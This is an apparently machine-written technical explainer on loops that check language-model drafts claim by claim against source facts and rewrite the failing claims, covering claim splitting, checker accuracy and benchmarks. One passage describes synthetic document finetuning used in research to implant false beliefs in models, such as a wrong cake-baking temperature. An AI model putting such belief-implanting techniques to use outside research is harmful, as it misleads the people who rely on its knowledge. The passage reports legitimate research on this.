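# Checking and rewriting language-model drafts against source facts in repeated passes: when the loop stops, how many passes to allow, and which errors it catches

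## How a draft-check-rewrite loop works

A draft-check-rewrite loop is a procedure for correcting factual errors in text written by a language model. These models can state an invented date as fluently as a real one, and researchers call such inventions hallucinations. The loop splits the text into single factual statements, compares each one with trusted material, rewrites the statements that fail, and checks the changed text again. It stops when a check finds nothing to change or after a fixed number of passes.

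The *draft* is the text being checked, whether original or rewritten. The *source facts* are the documents, records or lists it must agree with. A *claim* is one factual statement in the draft that a reader could check on its own. The *writer* produces the draft, the *checker* judges its claims, and the *rewriter* changes the ones that fail. One model may fill all three roles. The checker gives each claim a *verdict* of supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A *flag* is a verdict that sends a claim to the rewriter. A *pass* is one round of checking, plus the rewriting that follows if any claim is flagged.

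### A draft of four sentences

Suppose the source facts consist of a short note on a footbridge (both bridge and town are fictional):

> The Harnell footbridge opened on 12 May 1987. It is a steel bridge, 84 metres long. The town council paid for it. It closed for repairs in 2009 and reopened in 2011.

From this the writer produces four sentences:

> The Harnell footbridge opened in 1987. The steel bridge is 48 metres long. The town council paid for it after a petition by residents. It closed for repairs in 2009 and reopened two years later.

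The draft holds seven claims, and a competent checker returns these verdicts:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1987. | supported |
| The bridge is made of steel. | supported |
| The bridge is 48 metres long. | contradicted |
| The town council paid for the bridge. | supported |
| Residents petitioned for the bridge. | unverifiable |
| The bridge closed for repairs in 2009. | supported |
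| The bridge reopened two years after closing. | supported |

The check flags two claims, and the rewriter receives them with the note. It corrects the length using the figure in the note. The note has no replacement for the petition, so the rewriter cuts the words about it. The middle of the draft now reads: "The steel bridge is 84 metres long. The town council paid for it." The first and last sentences stay the same.

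The second pass starts from the new draft. The checker goes through every claim again, including those it has already approved, because rewriting can introduce errors, a problem known as *correction harm*. For example, the rewriter might have written 84 feet by mistake, and only a fresh check would find it. In this example, the checker finds that all six claims are supported, so the loop stops.

A loop reaches *convergence* when it stops with no flags left. The text can still be wrong, because the checker can miss errors. If it had misread 48 as 84 on both passes, the loop would still have converged, but the draft would have given the wrong length for the bridge.

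The whole procedure fits in eight lines:

```
draft = writer(task, source_facts)
for pass_number in 1 .. pass_cap:
    claims = split(draft)
    verdicts = checker(claims, source_facts)
    flagged = claims whose verdict is not "supported"
    if flagged is empty: return draft      # exit 1: clean check
    draft = rewriter(draft, flagged, source_facts)
return draft                               # exit 2: pass cap reached
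```

The first exit returns a draft in which the checker has flagged nothing. The second returns the latest draft when the loop reaches the *pass cap*, the maximum number of passes. The checker has not seen this draft, because the loop ends right after the last rewrite. If the program returns only the text, the user can't tell which exit produced it. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, give an algorithm with this structure, but it uses a numerical contradiction score where the pseudocode uses verdicts.

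### Contradicted, unsupported, false

In the example, the checker flagged the length because it contradicted the note, and the petition because the note didn't mention one. Neither flag shows what actually happened in Harnell. Residents may well have petitioned. The person who typed the note may have swapped two digits in the length, in which case the draft was right and the loop introduced an error. If the note has the wrong opening year, the draft repeats the mistake and the checker approves it.

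*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that edits text to agree with web pages. The paper mostly avoids calling this "fact-checking", because agreement with a source does not make a claim correct. One test sentence was that California produces more peaches than Georgia, the "Peach State", or anywhere else. A web search for the sentence itself found an article that supported it, but a search for the neutral question of which state produces the most peaches found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

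A claim that the source doesn't mention is harder to judge. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) took 30 claims from biographies by the search-based assistant PerplexityAI, all marked by human annotators as not supported by Wikipedia, and sorted them by cause. Thirteen contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven contradicted no particular sentence. One of them credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's mentions it. Min and colleagues counted these seven as contradictions too, reasoning that a full page would have mentioned such a thing if it were true. That inference is reasonable for a film star's credits but weak when the source is a two-line note about a bridge. It can also fail on Wikipedia, where three of the 30 turned out to be annotators' mistakes, typically because the information was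 not on the subject's own page. For example, Zamfir Arbore's page doesn't say that he worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but the newspaper's page confirms that he did. In another case, Wikipedia itself was inconsistent and wrong.

The builder of a loop therefore has to decide how to handle unverifiable claims. The pseudocode flags both unverifiable and contradicted claims, which suits a draft that must not go beyond its source. Other designs are more lenient. Xie and Ni's checker scores each claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (fully contradicted) and flags only scores above 0.5. A claim for which the checker has no evidence gets exactly 0.5, so it stays in the text. Gao and colleagues report that their system also tends to keep claims for which it finds no support, including some hallucinations. When a draft passes a lenient check, it means only that the checker found no clear contradiction.

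### Precision and recall

A checker can miss wrong claims and flag correct ones, so it takes two numbers to describe its mistakes. Suppose a draft has 20 claims, and a careful human reader checking it against the source facts finds 5 of them wrong. The checker flags 6 claims, of which 4 are wrong and 2 are correct.

- *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are wrong: 4 of 6, or 67%.
- *Recall* is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags: 4 of 5, or 80%.

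The two good claims that were flagged are *false alarms*, and the wrong claim that wasn't flagged is a *miss*. A false alarm may lead the model to rewrite a correct sentence needlessly. A miss stays in the draft unless a later pass catches it. It is easy to raise either precision or recall by letting the other fall. A checker that flagged all 20 claims would have perfect recall and 25% precision, while one that flagged only the most obvious error would have perfect precision and 20% recall.

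### Where the method came from

Four studies from 2022 and 2023 contributed most of the parts of the loop. RARR, the earliest, contributed the idea of retrieving evidence after the text is written and then editing the text as little as possible. A language model reads the passage and generates questions covering everything that needs checking. The system searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant snippet. The model then compares the passage with each snippet in turn, and edits the passage to agree with the snippet only if the two imply different answers to the question. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the length of the text.

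Gao and colleagues also measured how much of the original text survived editing, since an editor could score 100% on agreement with evidence by replacing the passage with a retrieved document. On answers to factual questions from Google's PaLM model, RARR raised the share of sentences that human judges could trace to the evidence from 35.4% to 43.4%, and it kept the original intent in 90% of cases. An older editor, EFEC, reached 48.3% but preserved the intent only 16% of the time. RARR goes through its evidence once, comparing each snippet with the passage as edited so far, but it never goes back to check the finished text.

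The idea of repeated passes came from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a method that doesn't use source facts. One model writes an answer, comments on it and uses the comments to revise it, for up to four rounds or until a stopping condition is met, such as a stop signal in its own feedback. Across seven tasks, including dialogue, code and acronyms, this improved results by about 20 percentage points on average. The method barely helped with mathematics, where ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the problems without it and 75.0% with it. The reason was that in 94% of cases the model's feedback was that everything looked good. Since about a quarter of the answers were wrong, it must have approved wrong answers on at least 19% of the problems. The gains exceeded 5% when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong.

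FActScore changed no text at all. What Min and colleagues contributed was a way of scoring it claim by claim, in place of a single verdict on a whole sentence or answer. For a text *y* with a set of claims *A* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

that is, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. They call this "factual precision", which invites confusion with the precision of a checker. The 20-claim draft above has a factual precision of 75%, because 15 of its claims are sound, and that figure grades the writer. The checker's 67% is a separate matter. In human evaluation of biographies against Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

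The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates these assumptions. Weighting all claims equally limits the score's usefulness for judging a loop, because an error about a minor award lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. The score also does not measure what a text leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less.

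The last of the four, Chain-of-Verification, checks a draft with a set of short questions. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) have a model draft an answer, plan questions that would test it, answer them, and write a final version. In their opening example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton when asked for politicians born in New York, but correctly answers Chicago when asked separately where she was born. On a set of such list questions, about 17% of the entries in Llama 65B's drafts were correct, yet the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly.

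On biographies, the best version of the method raised the FActScore from 55.9 to 71.4, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying the score by the number of facts gives rough counts per biography. Supported facts fell from about 9.3 to 8.8 and unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5, so most of the lost facts were unsupported.

Chain-of-Verification makes a single round of corrections and consults nothing outside the model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that the method may therefore confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this and named retrieval as the obvious extension. Of the four, only Self-Refine repeated its passes, and it had no source to check against. The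 loop in the pseudocode combines Self-Refine's repeated passes with FActScore's splitting of text into claims and RARR's use of evidence and small edits.

### Present uses

*VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) answers open-ended clinical questions through up to three rounds of retrieval, verification and generation, and a final check sends unsupported claims back for revision. Xie and Ni split news summaries into claims and compare each claim with the original article, Wikipedia and web results. They rewrite the contradicted claims and allow at most three passes.

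A less familiar use of the loop is making training data. Researchers who want a model to absorb a particular statement can train it on thousands of documents written as if the statement were true, a technique called synthetic document finetuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false beliefs, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. The source facts here are a description of an imaginary world in which the statement holds, and the documents must match that description. A checker that relied on its own knowledge of baking would flag the claims the researchers want to keep, because those claims are false even though they match the source.

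Slocum and colleagues' pipeline ends with a critique-and-revise step, in which a model criticises each document and then rewrites it. To find out what the revision should aim for, they started with poor documents, which had vague wording, leftover placeholders and details that contradicted the description, and had Anthropic's model Claude fix different faults in different versions. Removing inconsistencies and stating the facts more directly each strengthened the implanted belief substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

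They also varied the number of revision rounds. One round strengthened the belief compared with none, and a second left it unchanged or slightly weaker. This is indirect evidence against a routine second round in that setting, because the experiment measured what a model came to believe after training on the documents. It did not count the claims that disagreed with the description, so a second round could have removed more errors without changing the result.

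Later projects built on the same technique handle revision differently. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a single editor pass that removes placeholders, hedging and any allusion to the true fact. A mechanical screen then checks for very short documents and telltale strings. The pipeline in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has stages for document types, document ideas and the documents themselves, but none for revision.

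## Splitting the draft into claims and judging each one

In the pseudocode, `split` and `checker` together cut the draft into claims, find the source facts relevant to each claim, and decide whether those facts support it. A mistake in any of these three steps can produce a wrong verdict, and the verdict doesn't show which step failed.

### How small a claim should be

A sentence usually contains too many claims to judge as a single unit. In an experiment from *Averaging Bias* (2026), a language model split the sentences in two collections of summaries into about five claims each, and more than 99% of the sentences contained at least two. If one claim in five is wrong, a verdict on the whole sentence either misses the error or flags four correct claims along with it.

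Larger units also make errors harder to find. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared a system that checks a text in parts with one of its component models, which judged the whole text at once. On multi-sentence news summaries, the system correctly judged 15 that the single model got wrong. In eight of those, it was right because reading sentence by sentence isolated one wrong detail.

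The smallest possible pieces have their own problem. Suppose a draft says that a bridge closed because of flood damage. Split into "the bridge closed" and "the bridge had flood damage", both claims may be true even though the bridge closed for some other reason. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, studied this in medicine, where such links are common. They took 276 answers to medical questions, already divided into 5,755 small claims with physicians' labels, and regrouped the claims by hand into 2,524 larger units. They merged three kinds of material:

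- lists of properties that make sense only as a set;
- causal or conditional chains;
- conclusions together with their premises.

They kept standalone facts and changes of topic separate. They also separated false claims from the true ones around them, so that a checker would not approve a false claim as part of a mostly correct group. On three datasets, checkers found false content at least as well with the larger units as with the small ones. Among the kinds of claims that were merged, causal and conditional chains gained the most. The larger units also cut calls to the checker by 24–73%, though a splitting step that takes a lot of computation can cancel out that reduction.

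Studies disagree about whether splitting improves accuracy. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that it helps only when each small claim comes with its own evidence and the verdicts on those claims are reliable. A correction loop needs some splitting anyway, because the rewriter has to know which words to change. A sensible default is one claim for each fact that could be wrong by itself, with any reason kept in the same claim as the thing it explains.

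### Making each claim stand alone

*CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 and his Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at the "and" makes the second claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." A checker given only this claim can't identify "he", so the program detects the missing name and restores it.

Dates and conditions need the same treatment. In the footbridge draft, "reopened two years later" can't be checked without the closing date. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the model each sentence along with the two before it and the two after. The model first determines whether the sentence contains anything checkable, then rewrites it to stand alone, and then splits it. This order makes sense because the model still has the neighbouring text when it fills the gaps.

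Sometimes the missing context is the question that the draft answers. Without the patient's details, a checker can judge a unit only as a general medical statement. Iqbal and colleagues labelled each unit both as a general statement and for the patient in question, and the two labels differed for 124 of the 2,524 units (4.9%).

However, restoring context means rewriting the claim, and the model can correct errors as it rewrites. If the draft dates Einstein's prize to 1922, the splitter may write 1921, a date it learned in training. The checker then approves 1921, and the draft keeps the wrong year. For this reason, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) copies claims word for word. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) keeps the small pieces but judges the evidence against the full claim.

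A builder can reduce the risk by storing the original words beside each rewritten claim and by hiding the source facts from the splitter. Iqbal and colleagues' program records which sentences each unit came from. This record also shows which sentences produced no claim, which matters because a claim the splitter leaves out never gets checked.

Recent models split text into claims well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people examined 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original text and 13 that needed surrounding text to make sense. A similar inspection of veterinary answers in *VetScore* (2026) found faults in 11 of 120 passages, mostly small shifts of meaning and incomplete splits. Correcting them by hand changed the final scores only slightly.

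Benchmark statements can be much harder to check on their own. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and showed them to a model without their documents. They discarded about 42% as ambiguous or impossible to check alone, including "This is not considered overpopulation."

Small errors in splitting the draft into claims matter more in a loop than in an average score. If a claim contains an unresolved "this", the checker tends to mark it unverifiable, which may lead the rewriter to delete a correct sentence. If a claim contains two facts, the checker may approve both on the evidence for one.

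### Finding the passage

With a short source like the note on the footbridge, the program can give the checker the whole text, which removes the risk of a failed search. Long documents are still harder to check. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored about 81 on documents under 200 words and 76 to 77 on documents of 400 words or more, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Some of the long documents came from different datasets, so length may not explain the whole drop.

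When the source facts are too long to show in full, the program has to select passages from them. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave their checker at most eight passages of up to 2,400 characters each, and no more than 16,000 characters in total, so eight full-length passages would not fit. If the supporting text is left out because of these limits, the checker can mark a correct claim as unverifiable.

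Their invented example is the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The third shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search on the claim's wording may miss it. Searching again may also lose a passage that the checker needs, because the program makes a new selection each time and may replace that passage with another.

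To measure the effect of search, Pavlíček and colleagues checked the same 293 claims twice with the same model. The first run used small stores built from the evidence human annotators had chosen. The second used the full collections, which included about twenty million Wikipedia passages. With the best single search, accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower in the second run, and none of the more elaborate search procedures recovered the loss.

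The system also made errors in the easy run, even though a single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. It answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, and the checker had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave no definite verdict on 15 of those 33, and the software replaced the model's definite verdict on the other 18.

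One such claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its reasoning, the model concluded that the passage refuted the claim, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A validation rule then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

An unverifiable verdict may mean that the source doesn't mention the matter, that the search failed, or that the checker had the answer and didn't use it. Storing the retrieved passages with each verdict lets a person find out which. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) found that the number of errors its checker caught also depended on the size of the pieces the source was split into and on the search filters.

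### Reaching a verdict

Builders have three main options for judging a claim. The first is an *entailment model*, a classifier trained to compare two texts. Given a passage and a claim, it outputs entailment, contradiction or neutral, which correspond to supported, contradicted and unverifiable.

A general language model can do the same job from written instructions. Masimov and colleagues' checker returns one of the three verdicts, an identifier for the passage it relied on, and a one-line reason. The instructions determine how strict the checker is. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) instructs its checker to reject a claim if any important part is missing from the evidence, contradicted by it, wrong about a number or time, too broad, or embellished.

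The third option is a score with a threshold. Do Rosario and Atef also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability and writes no text. On 495 claims with human labels, it approved 23.2% of the unsupported ones. That rate fell to 10.7% among the 56% of claims with the most confident scores, and to 2.1% among the top 35%. A stricter threshold therefore lets fewer unsupported claims through but leaves more claims undecided, and the loop still needs a rule for those. The probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Of the claims that Jev rated as having about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported. A builder should therefore set the threshold using labelled examples from the task.

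*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) categorises the errors of a small checker. The checker sometimes approved a claim because its wording resembled the source, failed to combine information from several sentences, or misread negations or times. It also rejected claims over minor details that the source didn't spell out, and sometimes invented its justification.

Mechanical rules are not a safe way to judge claims, even claims about numbers. Hobbs and Hinson's system includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. Where this rule decided the verdict, it correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

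### The rule for unverifiable claims

The draft says residents petitioned for the Harnell footbridge, but the note doesn't mention a petition. If the loop flags only contradictions, the first pass flags the wrong length but not the petition, and the rewriter corrects the length. On the second pass, the checker finds six supported claims and one unverifiable claim, the petition. It flags nothing, so the loop stops with the petition still in the text.

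If the loop flags unverifiable claims too, it cuts the petition, as it did in the original example. Whether this improves the text depends on what happened in Harnell:

| Rule | Residents did petition | The writer invented the petition |
|---|---|---|
| Flag contradictions only | A true statement stays. | An invention stays. |
| Flag unverifiable claims too | The loop deletes a true statement. | The loop removes an invention. |

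More passes don't help, because neither rule gives the checker any new information about the petition.

The case for the strict rule is that sources rarely deny things that never happened. The note would not say that there was no petition. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a checker that compared claims with descriptions of single video frames. It caught 11 invented claims and labeled seven "neutral" and four "contradiction". A description of a frame without a car doesn't mention that the car is missing. A loop that flagged only contradictions would have missed the seven neutral claims. Eleven claims is a small sample, but the same reasoning applies to written sources.

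The strict rule works poorly when the draft is supposed to contain more than the source. Masimov and colleagues check answers about individual patients against general guidelines, which can't confirm any patient's details. Their program automatically marks claims about the patient as unverifiable and rewrites only contradicted claims. If it flagged the unverifiable claims too, the answer would lose the patient's details. The same applies to synthetic training documents. An article meant to teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F may name a bakery that isn't in the description of the imaginary world, and deleting the name would have no benefit.

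Researchers disagree on whether a true claim counts as an error when the source document doesn't support it. LLM-AggreFact, the main benchmark for checking claims against documents, labels such a claim unsupported. By contrast, the labelling instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) do not count correct additional details as hallucinations. A builder should find out which convention was used for a published score before relying on it.

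A loop can treat different kinds of unverifiable claims differently. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) label answers that a model writes from a software tool's output, marking contradictions of the output separately from unsupported additions. Ten people who reviewed 500 examples agreed with the contradiction labels 96% of the time and with the unsupported-addition labels 93% of the time, so people can usually tell the two apart. A loop could correct the contradictions, delete unverifiable names, figures and quotations, and leave harmless scene-setting alone.

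Either rule can give the wrong result when the search misses a relevant passage. The strict rule may delete a correct statement if the search misses the passage that supports it, while the lenient rule leaves an error in the text if the search misses the passage that contradicts it. A builder with a long source and a weak search should improve the search before choosing between the two rules.

### How accurate current checkers are

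LLM-AggreFact combines 11 collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They include news summaries, meeting summaries, Wikipedia sentences and long answers to questions, and the test set holds 29,320 claims. The score for each collection is its *balanced accuracy*:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of supported claims approved} + \text{share of unsupported claims caught}).$$

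The second share is the checker's recall. The overall score is the unweighted average over the 11 collections, so a collection with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371.

In November 2026 the best scores were about 79.5. GauntletScore, which combines three models from different providers, scored 79.51, according to Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells it. The best single model, nimble-v4-max, scored 79.45. The margin of error is about one point either way, so the two are effectively tied.

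Progress on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark has been slow. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which led when *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* appeared, scores 77.4. According to *ThinknCheck* (2026), a model with only one billion parameters reaches 78.1.

Checkers with similar scores can make different errors. On their 495 claims, Do Rosario and Atef measured a balanced accuracy of 73.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 73.3 for Jev, which cost 187 times less to run. (Jev scores 78.7 on the full test set, so these figures are not comparable with the leaderboard's.) Astra approved 14.1% of the unsupported claims, against Jev's 23.2%, but it also rejected 79 of the 297 supported claims, while Jev rejected 54. Allowing Astra more reasoning raised its score by only 0.3 points.

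To see what such rates mean for a single text, take a draft of 20 claims, 5 of them wrong. The table applies the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured for their system and for one of its component models:

| Checker and material | Wrong claims caught (of 5) | Correct claims flagged (of 15) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, average of 11 collections | 3.9 | 2.7 | 59% |
| One component model, same average | 3.3 | 1.6 | 67% |
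| Full system, long answers (LFQA) | 4.4 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Full system, news summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 2.9 | 0.8 | 79% |
| Full system, answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 3.0 | 5.9 | 33% |

On average, one of the best available checkers would miss about one of the five errors in a draft like this and flag about three good claims. If its misses were independent, it would catch all five errors in only 27% of such drafts.

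Precision also depends on how many errors the draft contains. If only one of the 20 claims were wrong, the full system would still raise three or four false alarms, and fewer than one flag in five would point to a real error. Precision therefore falls as the loop removes errors, because fewer remain for the next check to find.

### Errors in the human labels

Some of the apparent mistakes in these figures are mistakes by the people who labelled the claims. Seo and colleagues balanced their filtered collection to 1,749 examples, most of them from LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets, and ran four models on it. Where a model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that three further model judges accepted, people looked again. They inspected 344 examples:

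- 117 had the wrong label;
- 159 were ambiguous;
- in 68 the model was wrong.

Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the collection and ambiguous cases 9.1%. These are minimum figures for the sample, since nobody re-examined the examples where all the models agreed with the label. They can't be applied directly to the full benchmarks because of the earlier filtering and balancing.

Cleaning the labels dropped MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine checkers. The labels on the news summaries changed most. Of 47 examples labelled unsupported, only 21 kept that label after the review. Hobbs and Hinson's system caught just 58% of the claims labelled unsupported in this collection, so some of its misses may have been correct verdicts.

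Human labelers also often make the opposite error and miss real mistakes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two models check two other collections of news summaries, and two of the authors then reviewed disagreements with the human labels. The reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models reported an error missing from the labels, and in 27 of the 40 where both approved a summary labeled as wrong. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

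*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a similar effort, in which a model suggested overlooked errors and people reviewed the suggestions. This raised the number of known errors in the benchmark from 1,627 to 2,131. The rate of labeling mistakes can be lower for short biographical claims. In *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), a second review of 37 disagreements corrected 7 of 200 human labels.

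Faulty or debatable labels may account for much of the difficulty of ExpertQA, the hardest collection in the table above. *DeepFact* (2026) examined 36 claims on which its checker disagreed with ExpertQA and judged that 32 of the disagreements probably came from such labels.

Checkers are therefore probably better on clear claims than a score of 79.5 suggests. On Seo and colleagues' cleaned set, OpenAI's older model o1, given nine worked examples, reached a *macro F1* of 88.7, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across the two labels. However, that set leaves out ambiguous claims, which a real draft will contain. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples of ambiguity, the document gives a figure of 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the text is for, so the builder should settle it in the checker's instructions.

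## Choosing a checker that does not share the writer's mistakes

A checker that scores well on a benchmark can still fail in a loop if it tends to make the same mistakes as the writer. If both misread the length of the Harnell footbridge in the same way, the checker approves the wrong figure on every pass.

The writer's earlier reasoning can lead the checker into the same mistake, and so can the wording of the draft. The two may also be the same model, or similar models with similar weaknesses. The main designs differ in which of these causes they remove:

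| Checker | Extra cost | Shared errors it removes | Shared errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | One more message, but the model processes the whole conversation again | None | All |
| Same model, fresh context | A new call with the draft and the source facts | Errors from the writer's earlier reasoning | Errors from the draft's wording and the model's own weaknesses |
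| Different model | A second system to pay for and maintain | Some weaknesses of the writer's model | Weaknesses common to many models |
| Several models voting | One call per model for each check | Quirks of single models | Weaknesses common to many models |
| Deterministic test | Programming time, then almost nothing | Errors of model judgement, for claims the test can handle | Everything the test can't handle |

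None of these designs corrects a misleading source. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an assistant that searched an archive for documents from 1920. The search tool reported finding 20 documents, and the assistant concluded that the archive held exactly 20. Checkers that read the same output had the same incomplete information. When the researchers added the missing disclosures to such outputs, the checkers reversed most of their verdicts.

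### How a draft can mislead its checker

Most checkers read the source and the draft together. A language model's output depends on all the text before it, so the draft's claims can influence how the model describes the source. For example, a draft caption that mentions a boat makes the model more likely to report a boat in the picture.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, built a system called TIGER to reduce this effect. One example is a photo of a wakeboarder holding a tow rope, with no boat in view. Asked for a free description, the model Qwen2.5-Omni wrote that the rope was attached to a boat. Asked for a list of separate facts, it wrote that the rope led to something out of sight. Across pairs of things that often appear together, asking for a list reduced such inventions by a factor of about 2.6.

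TIGER uses these lists to check a draft:

1. Before any draft exists, the model lists the facts in the input, each as two things and the relation between them.
2. The model lists the facts in the draft in the same form, without access to the input.
3. A fixed formula compares the two lists and gives each claim in the draft a risk score.
4. The model rewrites the claims with the highest scores, and the program repeats the process from step 2.

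The risk score of a claim is

$$r = (1 - s) + \lambda c,$$

where *s* measures how well the input's list supports the claim, *c* measures how strongly a fact in that list conflicts with it, and λ sets the weight of conflicts. The same two lists always produce the same scores.

To find out which part of the design mattered, Zhao and colleagues compared four versions on photo captions:

| Version | Captions with an invented object | Similarity to human captions |
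|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.0% | 0.588 |
| The model reads photo and draft together and writes feedback | 8.0% | 0.528 |
| The model makes separate lists, then writes feedback from both | about 7% | 0.603 |
| Separate lists compared by formula (full TIGER) | 5.0% | 0.643 |

Reading the photo and draft together made the captions worse than leaving them unrepaired. The rise in invented objects from 7% to 8% is no larger than the usual variation between runs, but the fall in similarity is much larger. Using separate lists only brought invented objects back to their original level. The captions became better than the unrepaired ones when the formula was used to make the comparison.

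A second test used 1,000 photos of scenes such as beaches and kitchens, each missing an object common in such scenes. The feedback mentioned the missing object 5.0% of the time when the model read the photo and draft together, 4.0% when it wrote feedback from separate lists, and 2.0% with the formula. One explanation is that a model reading both lists side by side still reads the draft's claims. The measure is imperfect because it also counts feedback that correctly tells the rewriter to remove the object.

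The separation adds model calls and time. With five rounds of repair, TIGER used 12 model calls and 199 seconds per caption, compared with one call and 38.5 seconds without repair.

### Does separation help with text?

TIGER's benchmarks use images, audio and video, which the model has to interpret before it can list any facts. A written source already states its facts, so the model has less room to invent them, and extracting them separately probably helps less. But the draft can still influence the checker, since a model that has just read "48 metres" in the draft may misread the note's 84.

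Zhao and colleagues' closest test to a text setting used social media posts and news about five disasters, with six images for each disaster. TIGER raised the reports' average precision (the share of their facts that matched a reference list) from 0.65 to 0.96, and their recall (the share of the reference facts that they included) from 0.60 to 0.65. The test compared these reports with unrepaired ones, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the separation.

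*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a related design on text alone. A second model answers the user's question from the documents that the draft cites, without reading the draft. The program accepts the draft if the two answers share enough word pairs. Otherwise, it keeps the parts that agree and has the writer try again with more documents. On questions whose answers are lists, the combined score for correct answers and citations rose from 19.8 to 23.7 with GPT-3.5 as the writer, and from 24.6 to 27.5 with Google's text-unicorn.

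The scores were 22.0 and 27.2 when the writer's own model did the checking, so even the same model was a useful checker when it answered without seeing the draft. Some of the gain may have come from the extra documents, and both writer models are now old.

A model that checks its own work can repeat its mistakes even when the draft is hidden from it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, and each was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models. When they answered again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases.

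Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the original answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that the first check had accepted, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that also makes its checks narrower than the original task. It argues that a checker asked to solve the whole problem again can introduce a second set of errors, so the system's checker tests details such as names, dates and numbers. In the footbridge example, a developer could give the checker only the note and ask how long the bridge is. A program could then compare the answer with the draft.

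### A fresh context or a different model

Starting a new conversation is the simplest way to make the checker more independent. It can also reduce how much text the model has to process. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, puts a typical writing session at more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the finished text at about 5,000. In a loop, the new conversation needs the source facts as well as the finished text.

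Song's experiment used 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed them without any source facts. Reviews in a fresh context had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 28.6%. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, not significantly different. A second review in that conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh review. The result supports using a fresh context for repeated checks, but it doesn't show that a fresh context improves the first check.

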